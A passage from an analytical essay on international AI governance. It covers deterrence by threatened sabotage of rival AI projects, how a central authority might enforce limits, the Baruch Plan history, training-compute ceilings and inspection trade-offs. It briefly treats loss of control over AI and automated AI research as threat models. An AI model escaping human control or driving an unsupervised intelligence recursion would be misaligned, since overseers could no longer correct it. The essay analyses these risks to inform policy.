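| **Valuable permitted AI** | 100 | 20 | 30 | 0.58 |
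| **Holding back as bad as sabotage** | 100 | 20 | −20 | 1.00 |

Three independent attempts, each with a 45% chance of stopping the project, would together have just over a five-in-six chance of stopping it, so no single attack has to be that reliable. Real attempts might not be independent, though, since a project that can withstand one may be able to withstand the others.

The bigger prize shows why MIRI thinks denial may be too weak unless it makes failure almost certain. If a government expects success to bring world domination, even a small chance of it is enough to tempt them. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on its top rung, where attacks on things unrelated to AI add punishment to denial. In the table, raising the loss from 20 to 100 lowers the chance of failure needed to deter a government to 50%. But such attacks also make the danger of escalation much greater.

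Iskander Rehman and his co-authors at RAND raise a different problem, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival disabled it. If the two outcomes are equally bad, as in the last row, even the certainty of sabotage gives the state no reason to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps racing. Rivals can push the state towards safer methods by reserving their threats for especially risky ones, such as an intelligence recursion. The state would also have to spend money on protecting itself that it could have spent on research. The fourth row gives a rough idea of how selective threats might work. If a government can get 30 from AI that its rivals tolerate, it will give up the forbidden project once the chance of being stopped exceeds 0.58.

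This only works if rivals leave the permitted projects alone. Suppose they disable one in four by mistake, causing the same loss of 20. Holding back is then worth 17.5 instead of 30, and the threshold rises to 0.69. Inspections that prevent such mistakes would therefore make the threat more effective as well as protecting permitted projects.

The government may also worry that the project will end in disaster. If it sees a one-in-five chance of losing control and values that outcome at −100, the project is worth only 60 even without sabotage, and the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.75. If it values that outcome below −400, it won't try, whatever its rivals do.

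These numbers are only examples. They are based on the assumption that a disabled project stays disabled, and they leave out attitudes to risk. MIRI thinks a cautious leadership might hold back even when the expected value favours trying, because it would probably lose a huge investment. But it might also take risks it would normally avoid if it feared a rival was about to win.

### Why not a moratorium or a single project

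Hendrycks and colleagues prefer MAIM to a voluntary moratorium partly because states could work in secret or break their promises. They also doubt that governments would want to stop. Militaries want dangerous capabilities such as hacking, yet supporters of a moratorium expect the major powers to pause when tests show that a model has one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, the harms of a race can outweigh the benefits of winning it, as they would for a government that feared losing control enough. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that the tools of MAIM could support enforceable agreements, including a halt.

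The other option they reject is a monopoly, in which one project gets so far ahead that nobody can challenge it. Their main example is a US congressional commission's 2024 proposal to develop AGI, meaning AI that matches human abilities, through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. They argue that China would notice such a project and would not wait for it to succeed. Hendrycks adds in the podcast that the American lead had become too small to rely on. The idea still has some appeal in Washington. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece from September 2026, a November 2025 executive order compared America's task in a global technology race to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

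Hendrycks and colleagues also mention an international monopoly, a "CERN for AI", which would be a joint project named after the European physics laboratory. They compare it to the Baruch Plan and dismiss it mainly because policymakers have shown less interest in it. That is a reason to doubt that it will happen soon, but it is weak evidence about whether it would work. Their argument against an American project doesn't easily apply here, because China would have much less reason to sabotage a project that it helped to run. States outside the project might still feel threatened, and its members could still lose control of what they built.

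*Superintelligence Strategy* allows in its conclusion for a later intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision. Hendrycks says in the podcast that states might accept one if it came with clear benefit sharing, though only "much later on".

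## How a central authority would compel a state

Under MAIM, each government that feels threatened decides for itself when to act, whereas a central authority would follow a procedure. If inspectors reported that a data center was training a model above the permitted size, the authority would first have to determine that this broke the rule. Its members, or a board acting for them, would then vote on what to do. The authority would order the state to shut the data center down by a deadline. If the state refused, someone would have to cut off its supply of chips or electricity, or destroy the data center.

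The finding, the vote, the order and its execution must all succeed for the authority to stop a violator. If each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the authority stops about 66% of violators (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The government in the starting case for MAIM would hold back only if it expected others to stop more than five projects in six, or about 83%. For the authority to reach that figure, each step would have to succeed more than 95% of the time.

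The authority also has to act within the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to go from an open or detected breach to the forbidden result. If the authority needs two months for the finding, two weeks for the vote, a month for the deadline and two weeks to act, the process takes four months. That is fast enough if the breakout time is a year, but not if it is three months.

### Armies, orders and ownership

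An international body could coerce a state if it had its own armed forces, had the legal right to give its members orders, or owned what a state would need to cheat.

No international body has ever had an army of its own that could defeat a major power. The closest provision for one is Article 43 of the 1945 UN Charter, which calls on members to sign agreements placing forces at the Security Council's disposal, but no member has ever signed one. UN peacekeepers are troops that governments lend for a particular mission and can withdraw. An authority that could occupy an American or Chinese data centre against its owner's will would be close to a world government.

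It is easier to give a central authority the legal right to issue orders than a force of its own. The authority votes, and its members carry out the decision with their own customs officers, banks and soldiers, so enforcement depends on their obedience. Since few countries can make advanced AI chips, an embargo would need the cooperation of only a handful of governments, but any one of them could ruin it by continuing to sell.

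If the authority owned and ran the dangerous facilities itself, it would have less need to order anyone to stop. A state could cheat only by seizing one of these facilities or secretly building its own. Inspectors would recognise either more easily than the misuse of a facility the state was entitled to run.

### The Charter's route to force

The Security Council has more legal power to give orders than any other international body. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 40 lets it call for provisional measures while it considers the case, such as a halt to the activity that caused alarm. Under Article 41, it can order members to cut trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations with the offender. If it judges these measures inadequate, Article 42 allows it to use military force.

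The Council went through most of this sequence in 1990. It found a breach of the peace on 2 August, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, and demanded that Iraq withdraw. Four days later it ordered a trade embargo. On 29 November it authorised states to use force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991, and an American-led coalition began bombing two days after that deadline. The Council had no troops to send, so it depended on governments willing to fight. The process took five and a half months, even though nobody could seriously dispute the facts.

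A forbidden training run would be harder to prove than an invasion, but the Council would not have to wait for an invasion before acting. It has wide discretion over what counts as a threat to the peace, and the threat need not be imminent. Its authorisation could also make a preventive strike on a data centre lawful.

The weakness of relying on the UN Security Council is that its permanent members can veto action against themselves and their allies. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, any decision that isn't procedural needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and none of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) may vote against it. A state that is party to a dispute has to abstain when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully, but not when it is voting on sanctions or force. The United States and China, which lead in AI, could therefore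 each block enforcement against themselves, however good the inspectors were.

### International ownership of the atom

The American government faced this problem in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs and was considering how to put atomic energy under international control. A committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants for a plan. After about seven weeks, they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal.

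Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the plan started from the assumption that inspections alone would not be enough. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out that if any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors will find it very hard to establish that the purposes really are peaceful. They need only find a mine that the international agency does not own if the agency alone is allowed to mine uranium.

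The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would also build and run the plants that turned these materials into nuclear fuel, and it alone would research atomic explosives. Under the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, countries would keep most other research and the less dangerous reactors, subject to licences and inspection.

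Acheson's committee preferred this to an agency with "merely police-like powers", which it thought offered little hope of security. One advantage was that good scientists would be more willing to join an organisation that did research than one that only policed it. They would also be more likely to notice if somebody misused the technology.

The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against the country they stood in, because a UN guard could be "little more than a token". They wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a country that seized those on its own territory would gain no advantage over the others. A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning. The consultants estimated that the country would then need a year or more to produce enough bombs to affect a war, and other nations could use that time to defend themselves. Because the Authority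 would have owned the plants, finding that a country had broken the rules by seizing them would have been almost automatic, but states with armies would still have had to carry out any punishment. A history by Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the scheme as relying on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

The same design would work less well for AI, because a government that seized a data centre could start using its chips almost at once. A finished model is a computer file, so the government might copy it before anyone outside knew about the seizure. Spreading the facilities across countries would also give each host a head start if the agreement collapsed. The atomic planners had hoped to reduce this danger by "denaturing" fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that this proved technically impossible.

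### Baruch adds punishment

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, thought the consultants' plan was too weak on enforcement. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the Commission on 14 June, he kept the Authority but called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he made the plan friendlier to business by leaving mining and refining to private companies.

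His list of offences covered possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without a licence. Most of these have a counterpart in AI. A treaty could penalise a state for possessing a forbidden model or a secret stock of chips, seizing a supervised data centre, obstructing inspectors, or training a model without a licence.

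Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He wanted to leave the veto unchanged in all other matters, but here he thought there would be no time for a long debate. Another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but once the Authority had plants around the world, a country that seized one might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

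Baruch was much vaguer about what the punishment would be and who would carry it out. The treaty was to set penalties as severe as the nations wished, and he suggested that individuals could be tried on the principles used at Nuremberg. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret the plan as including the possibility of an atomic attack on a violator. Only the United States could have carried one out, and the plan would have let it keep making bombs until a later stage. Baruch's proposal would have removed the veto from the vote on punishment, but left enforcement to whichever states were willing to fight.

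Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the veto was "probably strategically worthless", since the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war. Their argument is convincing about war, which the United States could have threatened with or without a vote, but less so about an embargo, which works much better if every supplier has a legal duty to join it. AI depends heavily on a few suppliers, so the right to order an embargo could be worth having even if no state would go to war over a data centre.

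### The Soviet answer

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan. According to a press report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely. The Security Council would supervise the agreement, and its permanent members would keep their veto. Since the penalties would come from national law, a government that built a bomb in secret would have answered mainly to its own courts.

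Gromyko defended the veto in the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947). He said everybody agreed on punishing violators, and the only dispute was whether the Council would do it in accordance with the Charter. He argued that giving up the unanimity of the great powers would mean assuming from the start that they were the most likely to cheat. This was true, but those powers were also the countries best able to build a bomb. He also complained that the Authority would have the right to own and manage atomic plants but no real ability to exercise that right. The American consultants had admitted much the same when they described the guards as a token.

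Besides objecting over the veto, he told the Council in March 1947 that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in countries' internal affairs, according to *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. The two sides also disagreed about what should come first. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the United States wanted a working system of control before it gave up any bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban before serious negotiations began.

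Even so, the two sides had agreed on a good deal. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko accepted majority voting for the inspectors' day-to-day work, and called the veto over punishment the only major point of difference. On 30 December the Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report recommended that no country should have a veto over punishments, and suggested that a grave violation might give other states the right to defend themselves under the Charter. Each state could then have judged for itself whether to attack, as under mutual sabotage.

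No country had a veto in the Commission, but the Commission's report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The plan had failed by early 1947, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even without some of the obstacles they faced. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, while the Soviet Union wanted propaganda and information about the American programme. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents on the Soviet response, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks carefully but may not have believed agreement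 was possible or even desirable.

*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, draws a lesson for AI from this failure, arguing that it shows countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. That may well be true, but neither side expected the talks to succeed, so they are weak evidence of what governments would accept if they were trying to reach a deal. The talks also provide no evidence about whether the Authority could have stopped a state from cheating, because nobody ever set it up.

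### Who would coerce whom over AI

Plans for strict limits on AI often describe the limits in more detail than who would impose them on an unwilling government. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls on governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI systems, backed by law and by security features built into the chips. Developers of the most dangerous systems would also be strictly liable for any harm.

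In Aguirre's plan, national governments decide, and their regulators and courts act against companies. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. That might be enough to restrain a foreign company that has to buy its chips from one of them, but it would do little against a government that could make its own. For the longer term, he wants international agreements based on self-interest and common interest, as with the control of nuclear proliferation. His summary of the plan doesn't give any international body the power to coerce a state, so the agreements would have to be largely self-enforcing.

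Barnett and Scher go further towards international control with their Off Switch for halting dangerous AI development. But their summary leaves open who would decide that a state had broken the rules and who would act against it, and it lists the details of enforcing a halt among its research questions.

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" can be similarly misleading. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities and reports violations to the Security Council. It can withdraw its own assistance from an offender, but it can't impose an embargo or send troops. An AI agency with the same powers could inspect and report, but if it reported the United States or China, that country could veto any response by the Council.

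A multinational project with a monopoly on frontier AI would more closely resemble the Atomic Development Authority. In this strong version of the "CERN for AI", member states would pool their chips and researchers in one project and forbid frontier AI work everywhere else. A board of member governments would presumably decide what counted as a breach. Each member would act against companies on its own territory, and the project could punish a disobedient member by cutting off its access to the shared AI. The members would have to use their own embargoes, sabotage or armed forces against a country that had never joined.

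The project might become more powerful than its founders intended. Baruch wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, partly so that it could recognise misuse and partly because he thought the lead would itself be a source of power. An AI project with a similar lead could use its systems to find hidden data centres or disable them remotely. It could then enforce its decisions without an army, but any abuse of its power would be much more dangerous. If the whole project were located in one country, that country might be able to seize it.

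### The case for one enforcer

The main attraction of a central authority is that it replaces several private judgements with one public decision. Suppose five states each examine a project. Each has a 10% chance of mistaking a permitted project for a forbidden one, and an 80% chance of recognising a forbidden one. If they make their mistakes independently, the results depend heavily on how many of them have to agree before anyone acts:

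| States that must agree | Chance of action against a permitted project | Chance of action against a forbidden project |
|---|---|---|
| **Any one of the five** | 41% | over 99.9% |
| **Any three** | 0.9% | 94% |
| **All five** | 0.001% | 33% |

The first row resembles mutual sabotage, where one alarmed rival is enough to trigger action. Nearly every forbidden project is stopped, but so are two in five permitted ones, which gives governments much less reason to comply. The last row resembles a Security Council in which all five permanent members must be persuaded. It almost never stops a permitted project, but it misses two in three forbidden ones, and all of them if the accused is one of the five. A majority vote does well at both stopping forbidden projects and sparing permitted ones, which is the best argument for Baruch's position on the veto.

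In practice, some states would vote to protect their allies or against their enemies, and several might rely on the same faulty intelligence. Even so, an authority could reduce mistakes by publishing one standard of evidence in advance. If any unlicensed training run above a certain amount of computing power counted as a breach, a government would know what it had to do to be left alone. Under mutual sabotage, it has to guess what would alarm each of its rivals.

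A central authority could also make it less urgent to strike first. Under mutual sabotage, a government may attack on thin evidence because it fears that its last chance is about to pass. With a central authority, the government could report its suspicion and wait. It would do so only if it trusted the authority to act in time, and a process that took as long as the one in 1990 might be too slow. If an attack did become necessary, the authority could issue an order that named the building, set a deadline and stated what the owner had to do to avoid the attack. The owner would then have less reason to mistake a strike on one data centre for the start of a general war.

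Barnett and Scher reach a similar judgement about war. They rate its risk as low if countries build an Off Switch and halt frontier AI, and as high if countries rely on threats of sabotage. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low with a halt and medium with sabotage. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, and the ratings are based on their own judgement. They concede that a halt would be difficult to implement.

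Finally, an authority could divide the burden of enforcement among its members. Without one, several governments might all want a project stopped, but each might wait for another to sabotage it until it was too late, because the saboteur risks retaliation. An authority could, for example, order one member to withhold chips and another to freeze the violator's assets, and require the rest to compensate them for their losses.

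## Setting limits and detecting breaches

Somebody has to notice that a state has crossed a line before an authority can vote or a rival can strike. In diplomacy, a red line is a limit that a government sets, with a threat to respond if anyone crosses it. MIRI wants a red line for AI to meet three conditions. Nobody should be able to build a dangerous system without crossing the line, other states should be able to monitor it, and the government that sets it should be able to explain clearly where it lies.

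None of the limits proposed so far clearly meets all three. A ceiling on training compute is easy to state and fairly easy to monitor, but developers can build increasingly capable systems beneath it as algorithms improve. A limit on what an AI system can do addresses the danger directly, but outsiders can hardly measure a system's capabilities, and even its developers may discover them only after the system exists.

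### A ceiling on training compute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. Their treaty would instead limit computing power, because it is easier to define and measure.

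The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Developers may further train models that predate the treaty, but only with up to 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would have covered it. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system requires and they wanted some margin in case algorithms improve. They call all their numbers best guesses.

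The draft also limits how many chips anyone may hold without monitoring, since otherwise people could train large models in secret. The cap is equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. The cap is weaker against further training of old models, because the same chips would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on such training in about ten weeks.

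Anything bigger has to sit in a declared data centre, where inspectors can watch it. The difficulty is finding the clusters that a state doesn't declare. In this table, the last column scales the two-year figure in proportion to the number of chips:

| H100-equivalents | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | Easy | about 3 hours |
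| **10,000** | Probably fairly easy | about 28 hours |
| **1,000** | Unclear | about 12 days |
| **100** | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | about 4 months |
| **16** | Challenging | 2 years |

Intelligence agencies might never find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which could finish a forbidden training run in under two weeks. The low ceiling gives some protection, because if systems become dangerous only at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same cluster would need more than three years to train a dangerous system.

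### How a fixed ceiling decays

That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 (3⁵) over five years, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. A treaty that kept the same limit would therefore allow far more capable models.

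The draft's other limits weaken at the same rate. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which nobody has to report, would match one that the draft bans today. To give the same protection, the cap of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should do this.

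The decay could be much faster. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, reports estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the ceiling would lose as much in 16 months as in five years at 3-fold. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

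The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the limit immediately when delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China accept it. A lower limit also requires inspectors to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes algorithms more efficient. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such work, and governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Barnett agrees that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some such restriction. But a state might refuse to open its classified research programmes to foreigners, and tracking human researchers would help much less once AI systems could do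 the research themselves.

Developers can also make models more capable without a large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute on inference (running a finished model). The MIRI draft partly addresses this by counting fine-tuning as training, but it permits inference on existing models. *Beyond Training* surveys current and proposed compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any obligation to inference, though it still considers them useful as a first screen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who is more critical and calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

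A state might also spread one training run across many small clusters, each legal on its own. The draft counts chips networked to do one job as a single cluster, but someone has to discover the network. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data traffic between the clusters, but admits that a competent adversary might disguise it.

Once someone has trained a model above the ceiling, enforcing the ceiling can't undo the breach. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Nobody knows how to prove to other states that every copy of a model is gone, so after a single successful breach, inspectors would have to watch every cluster large enough to run it.

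### Limits on what AI can do

Governments could instead set the limit at a dangerous ability, such as expert-level virology or highly sophisticated hacking. MIRI points out that AI systems tend to improve at many tasks at once. A company that builds a better programming assistant will probably also make it better at hacking and AI research, so a limit on those abilities would also cover ordinary commercial products.

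Even developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Tests are not conclusive either, because later training, or software that lets the model use tools and work in steps, can add abilities that the test didn't find. A foreign government has to judge a model's abilities from a distance, perhaps from a spy's account of what the engineers believe.

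AI models are also reaching the limit of what current tests can measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. If a treaty set its limit at 40 hours, nobody could say with confidence whether a model had exceeded it. Harder tasks would help for a while, but Barnett objects more broadly that existing benchmarks often miss important abilities, which makes it hard to infer a level of risk from a score.

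### Automated AI research as a red line

Hendrycks has proposed drawing a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, the intelligence recursion that MAIM is mainly meant to prevent. MIRI objects that this is the latest point at which anyone could react. An AI company may already be using the same systems for legitimate software development, and could switch them to improving AI almost immediately. Rivals might not detect a fast recursion in time.

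It is also hard to tell when the line has been crossed, because automation increases gradually. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor moves in steps so small that no single one seems to justify a response. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, so it isn't a recursion. But a rival that waited for 100% would be acting at the most dangerous moment, and no lower figure is an obvious threshold.

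These figures come from the developers. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and OpenAI relied on its own measurements when it announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". If a foreign government might sabotage a company for reporting a high number, the company has a strong reason to stop publishing such numbers or to define them differently.

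MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Other states could then detect a breach while there was still time to stop it. However, this line would also delay many useful applications of AI. The purpose of the threat would become preventing advanced AI development altogether, whereas MAIM tries to deter only its most dangerous forms.

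Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a clear enough line because it would plainly warrant disruption. They add that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. But nobody has observed a recursion, so these projections are a weak basis for judging how long a government could wait.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Courts likewise apply vague words such as "reasonable", and people still obey the law. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague to work as a threshold, but they think governments could clarify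 what remains unclear by talking to each other.

The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. A country gains little by almost destroying its rival's power grid, but an AI developer gains something from every step towards automated research. Those steps are also harder to detect than a ruined grid.

States could set better limits if they had better information. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states seek inspections by threatening sabotage, but MIRI considers this circular because the threat requires a limit that rivals can monitor, and they can't monitor it without inspections. States could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI projects, but MIRI regards this as apparently unprecedented and likely to meet resistance as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a gentler approach, in which states begin with ambiguous threats and espionage, gain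 some transparency, and then set finer and earlier limits. Its success would depend on how much states could learn through espionage at the start.

### What rivals can see from outside

States cannot observe each other's AI development well enough to know when to act, according to *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits. In its examples, American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a powerful new model architecture and do nothing.

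The article objects that MAIM relies too heavily on compute, chips and data centres as signs of progress, when new algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built for considerably less than American frontier models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Spies would also have to follow work spread over many sites, including at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone, and the decisive progress might come in a spurt. The state being watched would also have good reason to spread false information understating its progress.

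A spy who learns how close a rival laboratory is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. The rival can't easily tell whether the spy came to check on its work or to steal it, and according to AI Frontiers, this suspicion would probably raise tensions.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not improve visibility. But a government that relies on sabotage has to act on what it sees, so its mistakes do more damage. A central authority would start with much the same evidence, but it could send inspectors to check before acting.

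### Why most alarms may be false

Even good intelligence produces mostly false alarms when few of the suspects are guilty. Suppose there are 1,000 suspect sites and 5% of them hold forbidden projects. An intelligence agency raises the alarm at 90% of the forbidden projects and, by mistake, at 10% of the permitted ones. International inspectors then visit every site with an alarm. They recognise 95% of the forbidden projects there and wrongly condemn 2% of the permitted ones:

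| | Forbidden projects | Permitted projects | Share that are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All suspect sites** | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| **Alarm from national intelligence** | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| **Alarm confirmed by inspectors** | 43 | 2 | 96% |

The agency has a 90% chance of judging any given site correctly, but two-thirds of its alarms are false. A government that acted on them would sabotage about two permitted projects for every forbidden one, and any of those attacks might start a war. If only 1% of the sites had forbidden projects, 8% of the alarms would be correct, and inspection would raise that share to 81%.

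The two steps together miss about seven of the 50 forbidden projects. Five never raise an alarm, so inspectors never visit them, and inspectors wrongly clear about two more. Inspection helps much less if the inspectors aren't independent. If they relied on the agency's misleading evidence and wrongly confirmed half its false alarms, only 47% of confirmed alarms would be right.

Inspectors can learn more than spies about a known site because they can count the chips and check how the chips are being used. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow connections are good evidence that a data centre isn't training a large model. Inspectors can also rerun a sample of the work that the operator declared and compare the results. Finding an undeclared site is more often a job for national intelligence agencies. They can pass their suspicions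 to inspectors, who can follow up if a treaty lets them demand access at short notice.

### Openness that helps an attacker

States often refuse to let inspectors in, even when the states are complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but whatever it reveals may also help an enemy attack.

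In their model, one state could arm in secret, and another offers it a reward for holding back. The first state has no reason to cheat in secret if

d × [s + t(1 − s)] × R ≥ d × s × G − k

Here t is the chance that the observer detects a secret project in a given period, and s is the chance that the project succeeds in that period. R is the reward for complying, which the state loses if the observer catches it or the project succeeds. G is how much better off the state would be after success than after punishment, k is the cost of the project, and d is the discount factor.

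An agreement requires more openness when a secret AI project could succeed faster. For example, suppose d is 0.9, R is 20, G is 45 and k is 2. The observer then needs to detect a project 17% of the time if it has a 20% chance of success each period, and 65% of the time if it has a 40% chance.

There is also an upper limit, because if inspections reveal too much, the observer gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible if it requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman find that without the upper limit, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement work, however tempting it was to cheat.

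Iraq is a clear case of inspections threatening a government's security. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore failed to reassure other states, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

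Under mutual sabotage, the government that monitors a rival is also the one likely to attack it. To confirm that a data centre is running only permitted work, the government's experts might need to study the power supply, the network and the software that controls the chips. They would need the same knowledge to disable the data centre. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 10 to a government, disabling its rival's permitted project would be worth 30, and a failed attempt would be worth −5. With a 20% chance of success, attempting sabotage is worth 2 on average, so the government keeps the agreement. If inspections raise the chance to 60%, an attempt is worth 16, and the government does better by breaking the agreement, even though the inspections found no violation.

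A supporter of MAIM could reply that AI projects are supposed to stay vulnerable, and that each side's vulnerability protects the other. But this arrangement requires each side to trust the other to leave its permitted projects alone. It also does little to reassure a state whose projects are much easier to sabotage than its rival's.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to examine. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies. Agreements were hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses looked alike, so that inspectors had to look closely, and the technology was also so widespread that close inspection exposed many other secrets. They call this combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. They suggest that states regulate how such technologies are used instead of who may possess them, but states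 would then respond only after the damage was done, which could be too late for a superintelligence.

Their forecast applies best to a treaty that tries to separate military AI from civilian AI. A compute ceiling separates large training runs from small ones, whoever conducts them, so inspectors may not need to learn what a model is for. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also predicts that arms control for AI in general will fail, but argues that states could control the development of superintelligence even if they resolved the trade-off imperfectly. Coe and Vaynman make a similar distinction about nuclear weapons. A few large plants produce nuclear material, whereas turning it into a bomb is a small job that could be done at many military bases. This supports MIRI's preference for setting limits at chip factories and big data centres, at least while dangerous systems still need them.

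An international inspectorate could ease the trade-off by telling governments only whether a site complied. The inspected state would have to trust it to keep the details secret. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, but Iraq still expected what they learned to reach the US government.

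## Whether sabotage would work and be believed

A government that discovers a forbidden project abroad still has to stop it. The threat of sabotage deters the project's owner only if the owner believes beforehand that its rival could stop the project and would dare to. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged another's frontier AI project, so both sides of the debate base their arguments on how data centres work and on past attacks on nuclear programmes.

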